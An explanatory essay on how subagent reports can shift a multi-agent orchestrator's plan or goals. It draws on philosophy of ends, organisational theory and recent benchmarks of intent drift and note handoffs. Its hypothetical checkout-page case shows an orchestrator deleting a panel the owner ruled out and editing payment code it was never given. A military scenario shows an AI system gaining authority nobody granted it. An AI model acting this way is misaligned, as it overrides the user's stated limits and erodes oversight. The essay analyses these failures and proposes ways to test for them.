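# How subagent reports change an orchestrator's goals

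## How subagent reports reach an orchestrator's plan

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and picks each step after reading what the previous one returned. Several agents often work on a large task at once. The orchestrator is the agent that is responsible for the whole task, assigns parts of it to other agents that it starts, called subagents, and decides what happens next. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, likens the orchestrator to a team lead and recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. Subagents report their results to the orchestrator, which uses them to plan its next steps, so a subagent that has never seen the user's request can still affect how it is carried out.

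An orchestrator divides work among subagents mainly because a model can read only a limited amount at once. A model's context is the text it has available when it produces its next output: its standing instructions, the user's request, its own earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. Developers measure context in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. In *Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison puts the typical limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and says benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. A subagent has its own context, so it can read a lot and send back a short report. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues from one incident in a coding session that the real value of a subagent is what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, not its speed. However, the orchestrator then has to judge the report without the material behind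 it.

Subagents' results shape the plan in only some multi-agent systems. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how these systems developed. In early frameworks such as MetaGPT, developers fixed the agents' roles by hand. Later systems generated a workflow for each task, but still before any agent began work. Results can change the plan once the orchestrator creates subagents during the work and reads earlier results before writing new instructions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a planner of this kind in *AgentOrchestra*. It gathers feedback from its subagents and replans when a step fails or the environment changes.

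### One cycle, from request to next decision

In a hypothetical case, the owner of an online shop asks an orchestrator to make the checkout page load in under two seconds without changing anything customers see. The page now takes 4.1 seconds.

The orchestrator cannot tell from the request where the time goes, so it starts a subagent to find out and writes its instructions, called the brief. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, Anthropic says a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic learned this from short briefs that went wrong. When an early orchestrator asked for little more than research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Teaching slides from UT Austin show a fuller brief,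 for finding out why a PDF schedule is out of date. The subagent must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It must not redesign the build system, and it must stop after one testable cause or twelve minutes.

Suppose the orchestrator asks a subagent to measure what makes the checkout page slow and suggest how to bring it under two seconds. The subagent doesn't see the condition about customers, which is only in the orchestrator's context.

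In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, that context contains the brief, a system prompt (standing instructions for that type of subagent) and in most cases the project's instruction files. It doesn't include the user's conversation with the orchestrator, so a limit the user mentioned only there reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator repeats it. Some built-in subagents, such as the one that searches code, also skip the project's instruction files. Anthropic reasons that the orchestrator still has those rules when it reads the results, and advises users to restate any rule the subagent itself must follow. In practice, this leaves the orchestrator to catch any suggestion that breaks a rule when it reads the report.

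The report is what the subagent sends back when it has finished. In the checkout case, the subagent attributes 2.3 seconds to the recommendation panel, 0.9 to images and 0.9 to the server, calls the panel "the problem", and suggests that the shop remove it. The timings are a finding, a claim about how things are. The phrase "the problem" is a framing, a description that stresses some of the situation and leaves out the rest, here that customers see the panel and may use it. The suggestion to remove the panel is a proposal, a next step or new subgoal for the orchestrator to take up.

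If the orchestrator follows the proposal, the page loads in 1.8 seconds but loses a visible part, which meets the user's target time but breaks the user's condition. Without the proposal, the finding supports a different course. Assuming that the three delays add up, the page would take 2.3 seconds even if the images and server took no time, so the panel does have to become faster. But if the panel loaded in under 0.2 seconds, it could stay where it is, with no other change to the page. The report gave accurate timings and answered the brief, but the orchestrator would be wrong to act on the proposal as though the brief were the whole request.

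### The same cycle in symbols

Feng and colleagues write the orchestrator's choice in one line:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *G*, *s*ₜ)

*G* is the user's goal. At round *t*, the state *s*ₜ records the orchestrator's past decisions and the results that finished subagents have returned. π is the orchestrator's policy, which in practice is a language model. Given *G* and *s*ₜ, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next action, and *a*ₜ is the action drawn from those probabilities. At each round, the orchestrator can either delegate again or finish with an answer.

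To delegate, the orchestrator writes a package containing a subgoal *g*ₜ, selected context, a set of tools and a step budget. The subagent's result, *o*ₜ, is then added to the record, and the next round begins from a longer state, *s*ₜ₊₁.

*G* is the same in every round, while *s* grows with every report. Two orchestrators with the same *G* but different reports can therefore behave quite differently, and a single orchestrator can do something in its fifth round that it would never have done in its first, although nobody has edited the goal. The formula also has no rule giving *G* more weight than *s*. Both are inputs to one model, and how much each affects the output depends on how developers trained the model and on the text it receives.

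In the checkout case, *s*₀ is empty before the first report, and the likely action is to measure. The report arrives as *o*₀, and its suggestion to remove the panel enters *s*₁. If the orchestrator agrees, removal becomes *g*₁, the subgoal of the next brief, and another subagent deletes the panel as its assigned task. The suggestion has then become an instruction, but *G* remains as the user wrote it.

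The notation has no symbol for what the user meant beyond the wording of *G*, or for the aim that a run of actions actually serves. The text of *G* can also be lost in long sessions. When a session outgrows the context, products replace earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an illustrated Claude Code session, shows the summary keeping the user's requests and intent but not the verbatim conversation. OpenAI turns on automatic compaction in its multi-agent service and applies it separately to the orchestrator and each subagent. After compaction, an orchestrator may be working from a paraphrase of the request, written by a model whose input included the subagents' reports.

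### What comes back in current products

How much of a subagent's work enters *s* depends on the product. Claude Code returns the subagent's final text and little else. In Anthropic's illustrated session, the user's request takes 40 tokens and the brief takes 120. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report to the orchestrator. The report is about 7 percent as long as the files but about ten times as long as the user's request.

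Claude Code saves each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. The user can open this file, but the transcript does not enter the orchestrator's context with the report. Subagents normally run in the background, so a report reaches the orchestrator in a later turn, when other work may already be under way. Claude Code places a header above each report that marks it as written by a subagent and without the user's authority.

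A fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far, so it knows more of what the user said than other subagents do. In current versions, Claude can start one without a request from the user. A fork working on the checkout page would have the condition about customers in its context. However, it still returns only its final result, so the orchestrator sees no more of the evidence than it would with another subagent.

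In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, which is in beta, a subagent can send the orchestrator messages while it works as well as a final answer when it finishes, all labelled with the subagent's name. The orchestrator can wait for these updates, pass on extra information, interrupt a subagent or give it another task. When it starts a subagent, it can also choose how much of its own context to share. A message sent partway through the work can change the plan while other subagents are still following the old one, which may prevent wasted effort or cause confusion. Early versions of Anthropic's research agents distracted one another with excessive updates. OpenAI encrypts messages between agents, so the records a developer receives show which agent wrote to which, but not what it wrote.

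PORCHESTRA, a research system from Feng and colleagues, takes mid-task communication further by letting a subagent pause and ask the orchestrator to change its subgoal, context, tools or budget. The request must include an account of the subagent's progress and what is blocking it, the change it wants, and the tool outputs that support the change, so that the orchestrator sees the grounds for the proposal. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, suggests in *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering* that subagents write what they learn to files instead of only replying to the main agent. This is meant to reduce the loss of information between agents, which LangChain compares to a game of telephone.

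Those losses can grow with each layer of subagents. By default, Claude Code lets subagents start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, and in an interactive terminal session only the top layer's summary returns to that conversation. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that critical details are often lost after several handoffs. The orchestrator may therefore be planning from a summary of a summary that gives no sign of what was lost.

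### Anthropic's research system

The research system in Anthropic's 2025 post is a product designed to feed subagent reports back into its strategy. When a user sends a question, the orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans an approach. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context so that the plan isn't lost when the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents in parallel, which each research part of the question, assess what they find and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can "create additional subagents or refine its strategy". Once it has enough, it stops the research and a separate agent adds the citations.

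Anthropic wants the plan to change here. It argues in its post that nobody can lay out the steps of open-ended research in advance, and that human researchers also follow leads as they emerge. In its internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

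That gain is only weak evidence that revising the strategy helped. The test compared a team of agents with a single agent, and the team also searched in parallel and read far more text. In Anthropic's analysis of a separate browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variance in performance by itself. An orchestrator that never changed its first plan might have shown much of the same advantage.

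The post also leaves open how far refinement may go. The word "strategy" could cover a lead agent's switch from news sites to company filings. It could also cover a larger change, in which the agent decides after reading a report that the user's question is really about something else. Anthropic graded the system's answers with a language model that scored factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness (whether the answer covered every aspect the user had requested), source quality and efficient use of tools. A grader using that completeness criterion would probably detect a missing part of the question but might well miss a shift in emphasis.

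### A second version of the checkout case

The checkout report answered the question in its brief, but reports can also include information that the orchestrator didn't request in any brief. Suppose another subagent, asked to shorten the server's 0.9 seconds, reads the payment logs and reports that one payment in twelve fails for a reason unrelated to speed.

Fixing the fault would not make the page load faster, and *G* does not mention payments. An orchestrator that kept strictly to the request could ignore the report and deliver a page that meets the two-second target but on which about 8 percent of payments still fail. It could instead tell the owner about the fault and keep working on the page. Or it could start a subagent to repair the payment code, though the owner never asked it to touch that code and a mistake there could do more harm than a slow page.

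The payment report enters *s* by the same route as the timings, and the formula treats the two alike. But following the panel report means giving up something the owner explicitly asked to keep, while the payment report concerns something the owner would almost certainly want and did not think to mention.

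## Changing the plan and changing the goal

The panel report and the payment report each gave the orchestrator a reason to do something it hadn't planned. We need four terms to say whether acting on either report would change its plan or its goal. The user's intent is what the user wants from the task, including any unstated limits. The stated goal is the request as the user worded it, which Feng and colleagues write as *G*. The working objective is what the orchestrator's current decisions aim at. The plan is the steps it intends to take towards that objective.

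Each of these can change while the other three stay the same. For example, the orchestrator changes only its plan if it intends to compress the images, then learns that the recommendation panel causes the longest delay and decides to work on the panel first.

An orchestrator's working objective can change while its plan stays the same. Say the plan is to speed up the panel and measure the page again. After several reports that contain only load times, the orchestrator would accept any page that loads in under two seconds, with or without the panel. Its next two steps are still the same, so the change shows only if the panel stays slow. This orchestrator would then delete the panel, while one that still aimed at the whole request would look for another way to speed it up or go back to the owner.

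The owner can change the stated goal without changing the intent by rewriting the request in clearer words. The intent can also change on its own, for example if the owner decides that having the page ready for Friday's sale matters more than saving the last half second, but tells nobody.

A correction makes the plan or the working objective serve the intent better. In goal drift, the working objective moves away from the intent. Because both are defined by the intent, an orchestrator can drift while following the request literally, and a correction can involve departing from the request's wording.

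### Four kinds of change

| Change | What happens | In the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| New means | The plan changes and the end stays the same | Work on the panel before the images |
| Specification | A vague end gains detail | Count the page as loaded only when every item on it is visible and usable |
| Corrected request | The orchestrator stops following a stated goal that is mistaken or incomplete and aims at what the user wanted from it | Turn to the failed payments, because they are what drives customers away |
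| Replacement | A different end takes the place of the old one | Aim for the fastest possible page, whatever customers lose |

Choosing new means is ordinary replanning. Specification is harder to classify, because the orchestrator changes its idea of the end yet seems to keep the same end. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can reason about ends in this way. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends, and gave the example of a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite side in his early-1960s paper *Deliberation is of Ends*. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends* (Cammack, 2013) cites Kolnai's paper as an example of the view that we choose only ends.

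*Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) argues that Aristotle's phrase for means, "toward the end", leaves room for reasoning about ends. Something can be toward an end because it causes the end, as a drug relieves pain, or because its existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". A faster server causes a checkout page to load quickly. Having every item visible and usable is part of what it means for the page to have loaded, so an orchestrator that adopts that definition has reasoned about the end itself.

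This may be wrong as a reading of Aristotle. Cammack argues that if deciding what counts as the end is part of deliberating about means, the distinction between ends and means disappears. On Cammack's account, Aristotle used "deliberate" only for practical matters within a person's power. He used other verbs, such as "search for" and "define", for reflection on ends, which nature sets and the individual does not choose. This account fits an orchestrator rather well, because the user sets the end and the orchestrator still has to work out what that end consists of.

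### Richardson's account of specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson gave the idea an exact form. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct both from deducing an action from a rule and from finding means to an end. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions for it. The first concerns what would satisfy each end if people read it as absolute, with no exceptions. If *S*(*e*) is the set of results that would satisfy end *e* on that reading, then *e*′ specifies *e* only if

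*S*(*e*′) ⊆ *S*(*e*)

Whatever satisfies the detailed version of a goal must also satisfy the original. The detailed version must also add something of substance, such as what, where, when, how or by whom, and not just make an exception. The added clause must be relevant to the original goal. In Furlan's medical example, the original goal is to respect patients' autonomy, and one specification of it is to respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent.

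In the checkout case, "every item on the page is visible and usable in under two seconds" meets all three conditions for a specification of "the page loads in under two seconds". The owner's other requirement was to change nothing customers see. The suggestion to remove the panel would turn this into "change nothing customers see, except the panel". That adds an exception instead of specifying the requirement, because a page without the panel satisfies the new version but fails the original.

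The payment repair fails for a different reason. "The page loads in under two seconds and no payment fails" is narrower than the request and adds a substantive requirement, but that requirement is unrelated to load time, so an orchestrator can't justify the repair as a detail of the speed goal. It would have to show that the owner already intended payments to work, which would make the repair a correction of an incomplete request.

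In a review of Richardson's book, Garver distinguishes revising an end from abandoning it. Someone who first wants national security may come to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. This revises the end by narrowing it to what that person's own actions can achieve. Someone who sets out to be a doctor, but finds law school more attractive the more they see of medicine, has abandoned one end for another.

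Many specifications of the same end can meet Richardson's three conditions. "Under two seconds" could become "under two seconds even on the oldest phone any customer uses", which might take weeks of extra work that the owner would never have paid for. Furlan objects that defenders of specification have not fully explained how to choose between rival versions. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes choosing the version that fits best with all of one's ends, which trained perception of the situation helps one notice. People can consult their own other ends, but an orchestrator has a few sentences from the user and a growing number of reports. It may therefore fit the goal to whatever the reports measure, so drift can begin with a specification that meets all three conditions.

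Furlan also doubts that a specification can both stay true to the original norm and change its content, as Richardson wants. The two seem compatible in terms of sets, since a smaller set inside the old one preserves the requirement and adds to it. But the objection is a serious one when ends conflict. If no page can both keep the panel and load in under two seconds, the sets *S* for the two conditions have no member in common, and making either set smaller cannot create one.

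Richardson starts from the idea that the ends we begin with need not be absolute, which offers a way out. Perhaps the owner never meant "anything customers see" to protect a panel that takes longer than the whole page should. But someone still has to decide that the condition doesn't apply here, and that means giving something up. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson leaves the conclusion of such an argument to "the sovereign deliberator". That deliberator is a person revising their own ends, so here the role belongs to the shop's owner.

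### When the request itself is mistaken

Specification assumes that the original goal was sound but too vague. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people in organisations learn from errors, described what happens when the objective is wrong. The education site infed credits them with the models of single-loop and double-loop learning in its overview *Chris Argyris*. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* explains that people in single-loop learning change their methods to reach an established objective, while in double-loop learning they change the objective. The usual analogy is a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching the heating on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop, while asking whether 68 is the right setting would be double-loop.

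Suppose the owner asked for a faster page because customers were abandoning their purchases and the owner thought slow loading was the cause. The payment report then shows that most of the lost customers left after a failed payment. A single-loop response would be to keep looking for better ways to cut the load time, while a double-loop response would be to question whether load time was the right target, since a two-second page would lose nearly as many customers as the old one.

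Double-loop learning includes replacing a goal as well as correcting it. A thermostat that lowered its setting to save fuel, and let the people in the room go cold, would also have changed its objective. Questioning the setting makes sense because those people want to be comfortable, and any new setting can be judged by their comfort. For an orchestrator, the standard is the user's intent. Argyris and Schön were writing about people, many of whom had some say in their organisation's aims. Their model helps describe what an orchestrator does when it questions a request, but it provides no evidence that orchestrators do this well.

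### Two tests of a change

Any of the four kinds of change can be good or bad. A change is bad if it doesn't serve the intent better, and even a change that does is bad if the orchestrator wasn't entitled to make it.

The intent test is about results, so the answer can depend on facts the orchestrator didn't know. Whether the orchestrator was entitled to act depends on what the user had requested, allowed or ruled out at the time, and on what such a job normally includes. The result, good or bad, doesn't change whether the orchestrator had permission.

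*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a military version of this distinction, between command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control, which modifies those conditions as the situation changes. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an AI system reorders priorities across several levels of command as events unfold. The system ends up with the authority to make those decisions, although nobody chose to give it that authority. An orchestrator could acquire authority in the same way, by acting on one sensible suggestion after another.

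In the checkout case, a plan that keeps the panel and makes it fast enough passes both tests. It gives the owner everything they requested, through the kind of technical change they asked for.

Fixing the payment failures without being asked may pass the intent test, since no shop owner wants payments to fail, but it may still fail the entitlement test. The owner may have a contract that lets only the payment provider edit that code, or may have frozen the code before an audit, and the files may not mention either. If the repair went wrong, it would fail both tests. Telling the owner about the fault provides most of the benefit without exceeding the orchestrator's authority.

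An orchestrator can also make a poor change that it has the authority to make. Suppose it reads the timings and decides to work on the server first because the server code is easier to edit. The owner left the order of work open, so the orchestrator isn't overstepping. But even removing all 0.9 seconds of server time would leave a page that takes 3.2 seconds to load, and the time spent on that work would be lost. Stricter permissions would not have prevented this mistake, but a better reading of the report would have.

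Removing the panel fails both tests, because the owner ruled out visible changes and would lose a part of the page that may bring in sales.

The kind of change doesn't determine whether it passes either test. An orchestrator usually has the authority to choose a new means to the same end, but not if it requires a paid service or access to customer records. Even replacing the goal can pass both tests if the owner has said in advance, "If two seconds turns out to be impossible, forget speed and make the page work better on phones."

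### Hard cases

A request can also rest on a false premise. Suppose the owner had written, "Compress the images so that the page loads in under two seconds." The images account for only 0.9 seconds of the load time, so compressing them can't meet that target. The owner still wants a fast page, and switching to the panel serves that intent better. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that measures this gap between request and intent. The researchers represent the true intent as a type of task plus a set of conditions, then write a request that misstates it, sometimes through a false premise. They run both the true intent and the request as worded, and keep the example only if the relationship between the two results is the one expected for that kind of fault. The benchmark shows that the intent and the stated goal can differ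 enough to produce different results, at least when the researchers fix the intent in advance. Its messages pass between a simulated user and an agent, and it includes no subagent reports.

It is less clear which of the aims behind a request an orchestrator should consider. The owner wants a fast page in order to keep customers, and needs customers in order to earn a living. Almost any change to the business could pass the intent test if the orchestrator judged it by whether it helps the owner earn a living. But the orchestrator is entitled to change only the web page it was given, so it can mention a better use for the owner's money but has no authority to act on it.

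The orchestrator might get the page under two seconds by letting the panel appear half a second after everything else. If the owner has never considered whether that delay changes something customers see, the intent test has no answer yet. Clearer instructions would help only up to a point. Furlan discusses the philosopher John McDowell's argument that a person's view of what is right may not be "susceptible of capture in any universal formula", however careful the rules, and a shop owner's taste in web pages may be no easier to write down. The orchestrator can choose a version of the page that would be acceptable however the owner settled the question. If there is no such version, the owner should decide.

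Asking the owner a question can also create a new preference. Zhang, Chao and colleagues include this in Drift-Bench++. When an agent's question touches on something the simulated user could want differently, the user may change the goal without fully stating the new one. The researchers programmed these changes, so the benchmark tests how agents cope with them but doesn't measure how often a question changes a real person's mind.

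Suppose the orchestrator replaces the panel with a small link, and the owner, who would have refused beforehand, likes the new page. The owner may have wanted a simpler page all along but been unable to picture it, in which case the change passed the intent test from the start. Or seeing the page may have changed what the owner wants. Either way, the orchestrator lacked permission when it acted. If expected approval counted as permission, any orchestrator confident enough of its own taste could override any condition, and if the owner turned out not to approve, customers would already have used the altered page. In this case, the orchestrator can avoid the problem by building the new version on a test copy, so the owner sees it before any customer does.

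A user may change their mind partway through a task, and the orchestrator may keep pursuing the original goal. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's intent as a set of separate requirements that the user can add, delete or replace. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with known answers into conversations in which a simulated user revises the request several times. The researchers gave eight models the same 125 tasks in two forms. When the final request came in a single message, the models fully solved between 58 and 64 percent of the tasks. When they had to work it out from the conversations with the most revisions, they fully solved between 18 and 26 percent.

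Length alone doesn't explain the loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single message scored 0.778 and a conversation with revisions scored 0.469, but a control conversation with the same number of turns and no revisions scored 0.734.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues use "intent drift" for the failure in which requirements the user has dropped still influence the answer. This differs from goal drift as defined above, because the orchestrator's objective need not have changed. An orchestrator that keeps following the last instruction it received may be entitled to do so and still serve the user's intent less well over time. So the two tests apply to a decision to continue as well as to a change.

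The same study describes how a requirement can keep affecting an agent's work after the user withdraws it. The agent may already have drawn conclusions and made plans from the requirement, and these can stay in the context and still look sensible. Two existing methods of summarising the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for no summarising. A separate component that listed the current requirements and removed both the old ones and the conclusions based on them raised the score to 0.467. The experiment involved one agent talking to one simulated user. But a subagent's report is also a conclusion drawn from an earlier version of the request, so an orchestrator probably has to recheck its reports as well as its plan when the user changes the request.

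### No agreed criterion for drift

The two tests define the difference between a good change and drift, but they don't give an observer a way to tell which one has occurred. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current testing lacks a criterion for goal drift. They write that telling acceptable adaptation from drift "remains an open challenge". Experiments have shown that agents can gradually move away from their assigned goals. Researchers have proposed measures such as goal persistence and goal-drift indices, but these are at an early stage and no standard exists.

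The paper's scenario of the system that reorders priorities shows why. The system might move a task up the list because new intelligence justifies it or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output is the same either way. Lower levels then receive new tasks based on the new order, so the uncertainty spreads down the hierarchy. This thought experiment is about orders going down, but the same difficulty arises with reports coming up. Someone who sees only that an orchestrator has stopped work on the images can't tell whether it learned from the timings that the panel matters more, or accepted the subagent's description of the panel as "the problem" and is now moving towards deleting it.

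Richard and colleagues split the tester's job into stages. The tester first separates a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, since the same agent can act differently on identical input. The tester then finds the cause and judges whether the change was warranted or was drift. The methods they survey mainly help with finding the cause. One method, state fuzzing, alters what is in an agent's memory while keeping its tools and environment the same. A tester could adapt this to the checkout case by running the orchestrator's decision many times with the subagent's suggestion in the report and many times without it. If the orchestrator removed the panel only when the suggestion was there, the tester would know that the suggestion led to the removal. Comparing runs can't show whether the owner would want the panel gone.

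Benchmarks such as Drift-Bench++ and IntentFlux avoid this problem because their designers write down the intent before the test begins. In real use, users leave part of their intent unstated and may not have fully formed it, so a general criterion for detecting drift from behaviour alone is unlikely. A tester who can specify the intent for a narrow task, or ask the user, has a better chance of detecting it.

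### Whether an orchestrator has a goal at all

A sceptic may object to any talk of an orchestrator's goals. An orchestrator has only its context to go on, and may have nothing else inside it that counts as an objective. If so, anyone who says its goal drifted is describing a change in something hidden that they have invented.

Both tests still apply despite the objection, because neither requires the orchestrator to have a goal. The first compares what the orchestrator did, or was set to do, with what the user wanted, and the second compares it with what the user allowed. Removing the panel fails both tests even if the orchestrator is only a process for continuing text.

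The distinction between a new plan and a new objective requires only a pattern in the orchestrator's decisions. Its "working objective" can mean the results that those decisions would tend towards across a range of circumstances. Suppose an orchestrator has dropped the panel from a draft of the page, and a later report offers a version that loads in 0.1 seconds. If the orchestrator puts the panel back, it had changed only its plan. If it leaves the panel out because the page is already fast enough, its decisions no longer tend towards everything the owner asked for. On this account, a single action rarely reveals the working objective, so an observer has to see several decisions or vary the circumstances to identify it.

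## Reported findings and the loss of uncertainty

A subagent can change what an orchestrator pursues without suggesting anything. Decision theory shows how. It describes a rational choice as picking the action *a* with the highest expected value,

Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*a*, *s*)

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the world is in state *s*, *U*(*a*, *s*) is how well the action serves the goal in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. A finding changes only *P*. But with a new *P*, a different action can come out on top even though *U* is the same as before.

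In the checkout case, the timings changed the orchestrator's belief about which means would work. Findings can also change which subgoals it thinks it can reach. Suppose a report states that the outside company supplying the recommendations takes more than two seconds to send them. An orchestrator that believes this will stop trying to speed up the panel and may conclude that it cannot meet both of the owner's conditions. If it chooses speed, its working objective no longer includes leaving the page as customers know it. The payment report affects a third kind of belief, about whether the request's premise is true.

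The owner needs to hear the finding about the supplier soon if it is true, but if it is false, the orchestrator gives up part of the request for no good reason. Its later decisions will all look sensible given that finding, so the error is hard to spot from the decisions alone.

### How a guess becomes a fact

The claim about the supplier could start as something much weaker. Suppose a subagent two levels below the orchestrator sends the supplier five test requests and waits between 2.1 and 2.4 seconds for each answer. It reports those times and adds that its test server may be slow. The subagent above it has several such reports to combine, so it writes that the supplier takes over two seconds to respond. The orchestrator's context then fills up, and the summary that replaces the older text reads "panel can't load in under two seconds". Each version is a passable summary of the one before,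 but the first summary dropped the doubt about the test server, and the second turned five measurements into a claim about what is possible.

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) describe this process in people and call it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Recipients can't easily judge whether the conclusion follows, so they mostly have to decide how much to trust the sender. Whoever is closest to the evidence therefore has a great deal of influence over decisions that formally belong to someone else.

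Organisations accept this because the alternative is overload. A chapter by Huber and Richard Daft in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) distinguishes summarising a message, which shortens it and keeps its meaning, from modifying it, which distorts the meaning. The two are hard to keep apart in practice, because the person who shortens a message also decides what matters in it. Some of the distortion Huber and Daft describe comes from self-interest, as when officials exaggerate whatever reflects well on them. But people also drop details that no longer seem to fit and invent others to fill obvious gaps without any such motive, and they do this more when they are overloaded.

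Distortion also grows with the number of levels a message passes through. Huber and Daft repeat an account from the Vietnam War in which a US Army division ordered its units never to burn down hamlets. The brigade added an exception for when the battalion was absolutely convinced that enemy fighters were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought there were any, and the company commander ordered the troops to burn it. The required degree of certainty was lost as the orders went down, just as a finding's degree of certainty is lost as it goes up.

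### Confidence laundering between agents

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe a similar loss between AI agents. One agent makes an uncertain decision and passes the result to another, which uses it as a premise. The paper calls this confidence laundering when the result looks so complete that the second agent trusts it more than it should. For example, a search query seems well chosen because it runs, or an answer seems well reasoned because it is fluent. In uncertainty absorption the receiver only lacks the evidence, whereas in laundering the form of the message also gives it a false reason for confidence.

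Their example is an agent choosing among three search queries. In one situation it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another the probabilities are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If the agent always sends the likeliest query, it sends the same one both times, and nothing in the query shows whether it was a clear favourite or barely ahead of the others. Shi and colleagues measure what is lost with entropy,

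*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the first situation has an entropy of 0.33 bits and the second 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.585 for three options. The message has an entropy of zero in both cases.

A confidence score would distinguish the two situations, but Shi and colleagues argue that it still leaves out too much. A score of 0.36 shows that a result is risky but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. The orchestrator should ask the user if it is unclear what they meant, but search again if the evidence is weak. Shi and colleagues would rather attach part of the first model's internal state to the message, in a form the second model can read.

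In one test, Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, answered questions by searching the web. Twenty answers were sampled for each question, and the model was treated as uncertain when they differed in meaning. A classifier then had to detect that uncertainty from what the model handed over. It did best with the model's internal state, less well with a score or a written description of the doubt, and worst with the answer alone.

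The test supports the claim that answers hide doubt, but it measured how much uncertainty a classifier could recover and did not involve an orchestrator choosing a plan. The remedy is also impractical for many current systems because it requires access to the subagent model's internals and an orchestrator that can use them, whereas agents in most products exchange text. In those products, the best available substitute is probably for the subagent to state plainly what it is unsure of.

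### What a chain of notes loses

A written note can only include what its writer noticed. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much knowledge survives when agents have to work something out and pass it on. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, scores from 0 to 5 according to how far the agent gets. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives when given those rules and in 0.6 percent without them.

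Liu compared two ways of learning a world over eight lives. In the first, one agent played all eight and remembered everything. In the second, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When it wrote its note, each agent had seen only the previous note and its own life.

All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent that remembered its earlier lives. Between 19 and 48 percent of the gain from that memory was lost when agents relied on notes instead. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life, and the other two improved even more slowly in the chain.

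To find the cause, Liu ran two more chains. In one, each new agent received the full record of all earlier lives. In the other, it received a 300-character note as before, but the writer of that note could read the full record. If *M* is the average score of the agent that remembers everything, *F* the score with the full record, *C* the score with notes written from the record and *R* the score with notes written from notes, the loss splits into

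*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The three terms are the marks lost by changing agents, by summarising once and by summarising summaries. On the ten worlds where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most marks, they were −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82. Changing agents caused no loss, and 70 percent of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. For GPT-6 Astra, also on its ten worst worlds, that share was 82 percent. Both models therefore avoided most of the loss when they wrote each note from the full record, without making the notes longer. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, the share was only 40 percent, because it also lost many marks when it summarised the full record.

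Liu attributes this to how much the writers had understood. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. After one life, it doesn't know which observations matter, so it leaves out ones the next agent would need for the comparison. In worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives, it lost almost nothing. Changing the writer's instructions barely helped. Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and in another version for a note of which rules the agent had verified, but neither helped nearly as much as giving the writer the record. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for raw observations.

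The same thing could happen to an orchestrator that receives several reports. Suppose one subagent measures delays in the panel and another measures delays in the server, and both see them mainly in the first minutes of each hour. Each reports only its average, because the timing looks like noise in a single set of measurements. An hourly backup is slowing down both, but the orchestrator can't discover this from the two averages.

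Mistakes also tended to persist. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note contained a wrong rule, the next agent's note repeated the error 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. Wrong rules were rare, at 6 percent of the facts in late notes.

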